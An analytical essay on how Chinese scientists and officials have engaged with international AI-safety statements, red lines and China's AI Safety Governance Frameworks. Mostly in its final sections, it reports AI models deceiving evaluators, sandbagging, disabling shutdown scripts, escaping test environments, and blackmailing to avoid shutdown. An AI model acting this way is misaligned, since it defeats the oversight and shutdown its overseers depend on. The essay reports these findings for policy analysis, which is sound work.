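The list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* has 24 names. FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum, for a total of 25. Of the twelve signatories from outside China, three worked at Canadian universities, three at American ones, two at Oxford, one in Singapore, and three for FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum. The thirteen in China divide as follows.

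| Main affiliation | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 4 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Yang Yaodong (Peking) |
| State or state-backed institutes | 4 | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| Companies | 4 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo) |
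| None listed | 1 | Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister |

Huang also holds a chair at Peking University, so one could count him as a fifth academic. Either way, eight of the thirteen worked mainly for state universities or for institutes that the state runs or supports. No serving Chinese minister or regulator signed, nor did anyone from Alibaba or Tencent. Li was ByteDance's head of research, but his signature did not bind the company.

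IDAIS's lists show 43 signatures from people working in China across the four statements, but these came from only 25 people, including Yao, who signed all four. At the first meeting, 4 of the 19 signatories worked in China, as did 13 in Beijing, 11 of 31 at the third meeting and 15 of 32 at the fourth.

### How the position changed from Oxford to London

The scientists first called for red lines at a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, but didn't say what they should be. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the statement. Under its proposal, if a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, "including all copies". In Beijing the participants listed the red lines but left out the shutdown rule, which would have been very hard to apply to open-weight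 models because nobody knows where all the copies are.

The Oxford statement also shows that the Chinese participants did not soften their message in their own language. The signatories write in the English version that they believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese version uses *jiang*, "will", instead of "may". Both versions ask developers to satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the lines, and the Chinese adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval.

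At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed enforcing the red lines through early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing one. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community" that the design was safe, and a government could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. States would also develop ways to check one another's claims, and would keep safety research separate from their rivalry over AI. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was vague about the risks. This is partly fair, but the signatories referred readers to the more specific Beijing list.

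When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI notes that the earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and global, verifiable red lines, which FAR.AI describes as limits on actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing rules had concerned abilities, so this was a looser standard, under which a model might be able to copy itself as long as it never did. It also fits poorly with the rest of the Shanghai statement, because if models can mislead their developers, a promise about their future behaviour is harder to check than a limit on what they are able to do.

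The London meeting of April 2026 was mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the central warning, that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. The university's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news item about preventing AI-driven attacks, includes the declaration's full text in Chinese and English. Loss of control appears only near the end of the declaration, among future risks, and the phrase "red lines" does not appear.

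Yet the London signatories described what was very nearly a breach of the Beijing rule on cyberattacks. They wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. The 2024 rule was that no system should have such an ability, but in 2026 the signatories wanted to control who could use it, with early access for trusted defenders, identity checks for other users and delayed release where necessary. This is a sensible response to a capability that already exists, and it avoids banning defenders' tools. It also suggests that developers can approach or cross a red line with no consequence beyond a new statement.

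The London text was tougher than its predecessors in that its signatories wanted governments and developers to write the thresholds for testing and delay into a legal compact, because they thought voluntary commitments would not be enough. They stressed that delay is especially important for open-weight models, so the Chinese signatories were asking for a limit that would affect their own country's leading companies.

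### Where the public appears

The Oxford signatories wanted public as well as private money for safety research. The Beijing signatories did not mention the public. The Venice signatories suggested that governments give AI engineers a personal duty to protect "the public interest", like the duty of doctors and lawyers. Neither FAR.AI's nor Concordia AI's summary of the Shanghai statement includes a role for the public. The London signatories warned that a catastrophe would destroy public trust in AI, as the Chernobyl disaster destroyed trust in nuclear power.

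The Venice statement calls AI safety a "global public good", an economics term for something that benefits everyone and from which nobody can be excluded, such as a stable climate. The term describes who gains from AI safety but doesn't address who should decide how much risk to accept. When the signatories discussed who should decide, they named regulators and independent experts.

Someone who signed all five statements could consistently believe that the public should have a veto over superintelligence, or that it should have no say. The scientists can be defended for leaving this open, because they were advising governments on a technical danger and discussing democratic theory would not have improved the advice.

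### Zeng Yi's alternative list

One Beijing signatory, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, did write about consent. Zeng also signed in Oxford and Venice. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the Beijing list a first step but "somewhat ad hoc", because no theory explains why it contains those five rules and not others.

They start from how an AI catastrophe might unfold. Something triggers a failure, such as a malicious command or an internal fault. The system then begins to cause harm, and finally the harm spreads until it threatens everyone. People could intervene at each stage, by screening out dangerous triggers, by noticing and stopping a failure quickly, or by slowing its spread. From this the researchers derive four red lines:

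- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
- It must not help anyone carry out actions that intentionally target the mass of people without their consent, such as mass surveillance or manipulation.
- It must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems, unless human operators authorise this.
- It must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or bring it no clear benefit.

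Zeng and his co-authors fit all five Beijing rules under oversight, infrastructure and research. The rule on mass action is new. It applies to people who use AI to gain power over others, whom the Beijing rule on power seeking does not cover. The researchers would allow exceptions where society approves. Approval could "derive indirectly from democratic processes" or come from each individual.

A leading Chinese signatory thus treats consent as a separate requirement that experts' views on safety do not satisfy, which is a good reason not to read his signature on the Beijing list as consent on anyone's behalf. His exception is still a problem in China. If the National People's Congress counts as a democratic process, as the Party maintains, a law could supply society's approval for mass surveillance without anyone having had a real chance to refuse. The rule also does not cover superintelligence,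 because a company that builds it to make money is not intentionally targeting anybody, however dangerous the result.

The rule on research also has a large loophole. Zeng and colleagues would allow dangerous or useless research if it is crucial for further AI development, and an ambitious laboratory would claim that nearly all its work meets this condition. They also leave aside the harm that might come from lacking advanced AI, for example if a worldwide halt left people with fewer tools against climate change. That is reasonable in a paper about disasters that AI itself causes, but members of the public deciding whether to keep a ban would have to consider both the harm AI might cause and the harm of going without it.

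### What the officials' presence meant

The Beijing meeting can be read as tacit official endorsement because free discussion is limited in China. A state-backed institute co-hosted an event with foreigners about restricting a technology that the leadership badly wants. Senior officials came to hear the result and, according to FAR.AI, liked it. If the authorities had found the red lines unacceptable, they could have stopped the meeting or kept the officials away. The series returned to China sixteen months later, with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner, and the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials.

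The only evidence that the officials were enthusiastic comes from the organisers, who had good reason to report it. The officials heard the statement after the scientists had finished it, so they had not negotiated the wording, and nobody has published a promise from them to do anything. Polite interest was also the easiest response to give. Their attendance doesn't show that they meant to adopt the red lines, because officials who only wanted to meet some of the world's best-known computer scientists would also have gone.

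Tacit agreement normally requires more than silence. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody raises one, the members have agreed, because they knew how the chair would interpret their silence and could easily have spoken up. Nothing suggests that anyone put such a question to the officials in Beijing. Their presence shows that they permitted the discussion and were probably curious about it. It is still useful evidence that Chinese scientists could call for international limits on AI in front of officials in the capital.

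Noema, a magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash Conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons at these conferences during the Cold War. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel, but nobody took their attendance as Soviet agreement to a treaty. The meetings were useful because they let ideas reach governments that were not yet ready to commit themselves.

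Something similar may have happened in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes its creation as a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI, a senior economic planning official said in July 2025 that CnAISDA's members had founded it with the government's support. Some of the dialogue's signatories also advise the state directly. Xue Lan, for instance, sits on a seven-member national expert committee on AI governance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. But the influence may not have come from the Beijing statement, since the same people were making the case through other channels.

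The Shanghai meeting provides somewhat better evidence of official support. On 24 July 2025, during the dialogue, Hinton and other experts met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of building a governance framework. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised risks such as loss of control, but notes that the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed. The publicity value of meeting a Nobel laureate two days before Shanghai hosted the World AI Conference could also explain why Chen received him.

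Two signatures on the Shanghai statement are more significant than that photograph. Wei Kai and Hu Naying both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that advises on AI policy, evaluates models and helps to write standards. Neither could commit the ministry, but both signed a demand for global red lines, which the officials in Beijing had not done. Their employer would also be one of the bodies that had to work out how to test for violations.

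## Chinese signatures on the superintelligence statement, and who the signatories are

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on superintelligence, which none of the dialogue statements did, so a Chinese scientist who signed it took a stronger position than one who signed only the Beijing red lines. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the two Tsinghua professors who helped to found the dialogues, both signed it. They were two of more than 800 early signatories, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a South Korean report on the launch.

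### Who signed

The organisers did little to advertise Chinese support. Hardin's launch announcement names more than two dozen supporters, none of them based in China. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter later that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, includes Yao in a short list of leading scientists with Bengio, Russell and Hinton. It also lists a "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives, without naming his company. This is probably Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, who had signed the Beijing red lines, but the name is common in China. A mistake would matter because he would be the only head of a leading Chinese AI company to have signed the superintelligence statement.

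If he did sign, he may have thought he was giving up very little because the ban would not affect Zhipu for years. Three weeks before the launch, he said that AI would probably surpass people only in some respects by 2030, and that the concept of superintelligence was too vague for a precise date, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies generally believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI) but not yet in superintelligence.

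Zhipu has since become more ambitious. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) describes an internal letter in which founder Tang Jie put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial success. His four technical priorities included "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". One could support both this plan and the ban if AGI and superintelligence are far enough apart for a company to stop between them. A signatory who commented on thezvi's post doubted that they are. He wanted the ban to also cover AGI because, he argued, anyone with a human-level system could make it superhuman by adding hardware.

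Neither the launch announcement nor the newsletter names anyone from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Tencent, although the newsletter reports signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An engineer at one of the Chinese companies could have signed online without attracting attention, but a signature from one of their leaders would have been news.

There is no good evidence that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed the superintelligence statement, although both signed the Beijing red lines and would be natural supporters. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists two earlier AI safety texts that Zeng signed but does not mention this one. MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled the list to show that China is willing to cooperate,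 so it had good reason to include such a signature. The best count of prominent signatories in China is therefore two, with Zhang Peng a probable third.

The Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement. If people in China had signed in proportion to their share of the world's population, they would account for more than 22,000 of these. The total does not show how many people in China signed, and even an exact figure would be a poor guide to Chinese opinion, because an online petition counts only people who came across it and cared enough to sign. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō had collected for the same petition.

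### What the earlier texts asked for

Chinese scientists had already signed two international texts on AI risk in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) found three Chinese experts among the statement's first 370 or so signatories.

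| | Pause letter | Extinction-risk statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When the restriction ends | After at least six months | No restriction | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public agrees to it |
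| Prominent signatories in China | Zeng Yi | Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, probably Zhang Peng |

The extinction-risk statement was the easiest to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it and went on building more powerful systems, which nothing in the statement ruled out. A Chinese signature on it is evidence that the signatory takes the danger seriously, but not of what they would do about it.

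The pause letter made a definite request, a six-month pause, but mostly of Americans. No Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 in March 2023, so the pause would have helped Chinese developers catch up. Zeng may well have signed out of sincere worry, but he was not asking his own country to give up much. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

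By October 2025 the leading Chinese models were close enough to the American ones that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would have restricted both countries, so Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were asking more of China than Zeng had. But as thezvi points out, anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect a sensible ban to change little in the meantime.

The Statement on Superintelligence is also the only one of the three that makes a decision depend on the public's agreement. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang endorsed its position that a scientific consensus on safety would not be enough to lift the ban. Using their signatures as a replacement for the Chinese public's consent would contradict the statement they signed.

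### Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang

Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose elite undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, trains many of the people who go on to China's best AI start-ups and laboratories. He also heads the university's newer College of AI. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report that Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

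His public warnings have been far more alarming than the Statement. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he described AI as a new species many times more powerful than people and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". According to MIRI, he said in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He signed four months later, after more than a year of such warnings, so it is unlikely that he did so only to please foreign colleagues.

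Ya-Qin Zhang ran Baidu before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Bengio. He is the only prominent person in China known to have signed both the extinction-risk statement and the Statement on Superintelligence.

Tsinghua University describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for foreign citizens. If he is a foreign citizen, only one of the two confirmed signatories belongs to the public whose consent is in question. His citizenship has no bearing on his expertise or on how well he knows Chinese officials.

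### Zeng Yi and the People's Daily

Whether or not he signed the Statement, Zeng has explained its concerns to more Chinese readers than either man who did. He made his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for dangerous behaviour. He also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) and the Carnegie study. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people.

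On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, printed a conversation between Zeng and one of its own commentators, Peng Fei. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence", begins with the Statement. Peng observed that many scientists and public figures had signed it and asked Zeng why. But Peng described it as a call to *zanhuan*, or postpone, the development of superintelligence, which is milder than "prohibition". He also left out both conditions for lifting the ban, so readers did not learn that the signatories wanted the public to agree to superintelligence first.

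Zeng replied that AGI has many good uses, but that superintelligence might become conscious and escape human understanding and control. He cited research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they recognised they were being tested. Developers now teach models human values largely by rewarding the answers people prefer, a method Zeng thought would probably fail with a superintelligence. He wanted an international body with real power to coordinate the response, and said it was better to slow down a little than to lead human society into irreversible danger.

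He stopped short of supporting a ban. He made safety the first principle of developing superintelligence, which assumes that somebody will develop it. He also gave the job of preventing reckless development to governments, "especially developed countries" with advanced technology. Since Chinese officials class China as a developing country, a reader could take this as a demand on the United States. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), has "those countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly includes China. The English excerpts also omit the research on deception, and the editors added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

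The paper's own commentator raised a foreign campaign and asked sympathetic questions about it, which is good evidence that the Party's press considers the subject fit for discussion. The conversation is weaker evidence that the Party wants a limit, because Zeng praised China's existing proposals for global governance and named no Chinese company or project that should slow down.

Zeng has since repeated his warning in China. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of extinction remained. He also said that nobody would ever build an AI system that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions for them. The news site Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), which takes its title from his remark about extinction, identifies him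 as a chair professor at Renmin University.

If that claim is true, regulators could never lift a ban that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe with mathematical certainty. Scientists could instead agree to accept a very small risk, as engineers do with bridges and aircraft. But the public, as much as Zeng, should decide how small that risk must be.

### Xue Lan in Washington

Xue is a scholar of public policy and the closest of the four to government. He advises the State Council and leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, including the principle that AI must always remain under human control. He and Yao contributed to a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

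On 30 April 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke at a public discussion of existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that scientists had neither the evidence nor a practical method to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. On his view, the Statement's first condition is unmet. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, reports that all four speakers thought AI could plausibly become uncontrollable and that governments were doing too little about it. It does not mention a ban.

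Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue replied that Chinese regulators act quickly, even if their rules have holes, and fix the rules later. He said they try to work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is clear danger to the public interest. He admitted that the system had weaknesses but thought it had supported AI development in a balanced way.

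Fixing rules later is a reasonable way to regulate a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because officials can see the harm and respond. It would not work for an irreversible failure. Xue's exception for clear dangers could justify stricter treatment, but he did not say whether it covers superintelligence.

Xue also rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. He proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries could work together on safety technology, common standards and monitoring. He sounded as if he were explaining and defending his government's policy to foreigners, with some minor criticism. That makes him a useful guide to official thinking, but it also makes his own opinions harder to tell from his government's.

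### How they reach the government

Singer and colleagues explain that academics often carry policy ideas to China's leaders. Tsinghua has both technical expertise and exceptional political connections. The scholars' most visible success is CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association, which lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came partly from abroad. In November 2023 China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. At the same summit, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, and some of China's leading experts began to want one too. Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. The next month, a meeting of the Party leadership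 called for a system to supervise AI safety.

Several groups then competed for the role. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and new institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. The role eventually went to a coalition, CnAISDA, so the government did not have to choose one group. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted its launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry.

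CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other members have run evaluations. Some of the members' tests check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues were most surprised that the members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, which supports industry and had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative help, or to argue for development against the members who care most about safety.

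Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly what authority CnAISDA has. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim to official support credible but cannot establish its precise relationship with the government. Its membership is also unclear. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, does not appear on its website, but she wrote a newspaper article about the launch and seems to be closely involved. MIRI calls the association "China's own AI safety institute", which suggests a government agency more strongly than the Carnegie evidence supports.

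This ambiguity is convenient for Beijing because officials can adopt a CnAISDA proposal if foreign governments welcome it, or dismiss it as the opinion of some professors if it becomes embarrassing. But when Yao or Xue calls for a limit on AI, a foreign negotiator cannot tell whether the State Council would honour it.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home remained economic growth. They also see signs in one of Xi's speeches that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. Both could be true, because officials who set up an association for diplomatic reasons may still listen to its members.

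### Whom they speak for

CnAISDA represents China abroad as an industry delegation might, but this gives its members no authority from the Chinese public. Xue's institute reports only one speaker in Washington, Sanders, describing what Chinese citizens want. He closed by saying that people in the United States, China and elsewhere expected their governments to work together against catastrophic risks. He may be right, but an American senator is no better placed to speak for Chinese citizens than a Tsinghua professor.

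It is also unclear how far the signatories represent Chinese experts. The three texts have five known prominent signatories in China, if one counts Zhang Peng. Three work at Tsinghua, and four also signed the Beijing red lines. Their foreign contacts overlap too. Tegmark encouraged the idea of a Chinese safety institute in 2024, his organisation launched the Statement in 2025, and he appeared with Xue and Zeng in 2026. A foreigner who attends all these events could easily mistake the views of one group of acquaintances for a national consensus.

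Other Chinese scholars approach superintelligence differently. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose ethical contracts between people and machines. None of the four people profiled here is among the report's nine expert advisers, who come from institutions including Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national institute for electronics standards. Studying how to live with superintelligence does not imply opposition to a ban, but it starts from a different question.

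Policymakers' views seem even further from those of the signatories. They largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Yao's prediction that people will be eliminated if they do nothing, unless officials believe they are already doing enough.

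The case for treating the signatures as evidence about the state rests on the careers of Yao, Xue and Zeng. China's leaders have honoured Yao, consulted Xue and kept Zeng on a national committee while the three were warning about catastrophe. If the leaders had thought the warnings foolish or disloyal, they could have found other advisers. The scientists also address their warnings to domestic audiences, as in the People's Daily conversation, which was in Chinese and for readers in China. Speeches at the World AI Conference and the World Peace Forum are weaker evidence of this because both events attract many foreign guests.

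A sceptic would answer that they are trusted because they know how far they can go. Researchers with long careers internationally and in Beijing know which phrases foreign colleagues like to hear and which ones officials will accept. In the speeches, interviews and signed texts described here, none of them asked a particular Chinese laboratory to halt a particular project. Yao's official honours also prove less than they might seem to, because Xi's letter praised his scientific work, not his views on extinction.

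The sceptic is probably right that Yao's signature is weak evidence of official commitment. The Party's newspaper discussed the Statement sympathetically less than three months after its launch, so even a government with no intention of limiting AI would probably have let him sign. But the sceptic is probably wrong about the scientists themselves. Yao and Zeng have described the danger so bluntly, and for so long, that official permission alone is a poor explanation of what they say. Officials who only wanted agreeable representatives at foreign conferences could have found scientists who did not talk about human extinction.

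## China's official AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to an official position than the statements Andrew Yao signs, because the standards committee writes the framework under the guidance of the CAC, the main AI regulator. Yao does not commit anyone in government when he signs a statement. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In each version, the drafters list the risks they see in AI and recommend measures against them.

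### How the passage on loss of control changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns about uncontrollable AI in a single sentence, which comes last in the list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. It warns that AI may one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

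Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that version 1.0 gave frontier risks substantial treatment. The framework was direct for a first official text, but its remedy was much weaker. A table at the end pairs each risk with countermeasures. The only technical one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. A ministry could use such controls to switch off its own system, but not a copy running on someone else's servers.

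None of the four governing principles in version 1.0 concerns loss of control. The principle of preventing it seems to have entered with version 2.0, which has a new appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), human control comes first in this appendix. People should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an explainer for Chinese readers, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

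TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a fifth governing principle whose title includes "preventing loss of control". Under this principle, China should develop laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The wording closely follows a speech Xi gave two months earlier, as quoted by MIRI, and much the same list reappeared in the joint guidance that the Party and government published in October. This gives the principle more political weight than a standards committee could, but also makes it a poor guide to what the committee's experts would have written on their own.

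Two smaller changes go in the same direction. Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2024, promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026, the framework had added risks to human survival and development. It also called for China to help develop shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks, which version 1.0 did not mention.

However, the frameworks use "loss of control" in several senses, so not every mention expresses official worry about superintelligence. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the university's centre for international security, finds no established definition of the phrase for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes a system that stops working as intended from people losing the ability to manage it. The frameworks use the phrase for both, and for other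 things. In version 1.0 it also covers software in finance or transport that fails after an attack. In a passage of version 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer quote, loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons means that terrorists might obtain it. In version 3.0 the phrase can mean a single warehouse robot going wrong.

### Self-improvement, deception and agents

In the preface to version 3.0, the drafters write that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (translation as used in Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), in which models learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve themselves. They ask whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what people can foresee and control, and call for attention and vigilance.

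In 2024, TC260 described uncontrollable AI as a future risk. In 2026, it described recursive self-improvement, the mechanism that many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence, as already under way. The passage calls for attention and vigilance, but these do not require developers to do anything. A company such as Zhipu could pursue its plan for a self-training model without contradicting it. Under the Beijing red line, a person would have to approve and assist each improvement.

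The drafters are more concrete about deception, which version 1.0 did not cover at all, at least in the sense of a model deceiving the people who test it. They now list models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box describes cases from industry reports:

- After a user ordered a shutdown, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
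- Some models recognised that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation.
- Some models trying to raise their test scores found flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety test results harder to trust. The reasoning behind the Beijing rule on deception is similar.

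A separate section covers AI agents. The drafters worry that an agent might misuse its permissions, misunderstand its goal or have the goal hijacked, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false memories and act on them. They also describe an agent that starts with a legitimate task, decides along the way to attack another system, and does so without being asked. In serious cases, they write, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview for the state broadcaster. He said that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, so an agent's actions online now affect the physical world.

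The drafters name no company in their box on autonomous behaviour. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, does name companies in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Most of its examples of resistance and deception involve American models, including OpenAI's o3, which avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario where it faced shutdown. Chinese officials can accept such evidence without admitting that a Chinese laboratory has done anything wrong, but they would need much more courage to publish the same findings about a national champion.

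### The frameworks beside the Beijing red lines

All five of the Beijing red lines have some counterpart in the frameworks, and they appear there as risks, not as prohibitions.

| Beijing red line | Closest passages in the frameworks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | 1.0: AI "conducting self-replication". 3.0: models that recursively improve themselves | Replication is a risk to manage, and self-improvement is a trend to watch |
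| Power seeking | 1.0: AI "seeking for external power". 3.0: models that take permissions and resources without authorisation | Risk to manage |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 1.0: AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain such weapons. 2.0: terrorists who acquire the knowledge through AI | Risk to manage, with sensitive data to be kept out of training |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | 1.0: people who use AI for "automatic cyberattacks". 3.0: agents that form an intention to attack and act on it | Risk to manage |
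| Deception of designers or regulators | 1.0: nothing. 3.0: models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities | Risk to manage |

The rule on weapons is the closest to a prohibition. Under both versions 1.0 and 2.0, developers should exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. The red line instead restricts what the finished model can do. A developer could follow the guidance by removing every dangerous document and still cross the red line if the model worked out the chemistry from ordinary textbooks.

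The wording of version 1.0 on replication and power seeking closely resembles that of the Beijing list, which Chinese scientists had presented to officials six months earlier. Version 1.0 also recommends registering AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, much as the Beijing signatories had asked. The scientists may have influenced the drafters, but the drafters could also have taken both ideas from international discussion of AI risk, where they were already common.

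Under the fifth principle of version 3.0, AI must always remain under human control. As a goal, this is arguably stricter than any red line, because it rules out building a superintelligence that people could not control, which covers much of what the Statement on Superintelligence is about. But nothing in the principle or the passages in the table requires developers to stop if they cannot show that they have met the goal. The Beijing signatories would require developers to demonstrate safety first.

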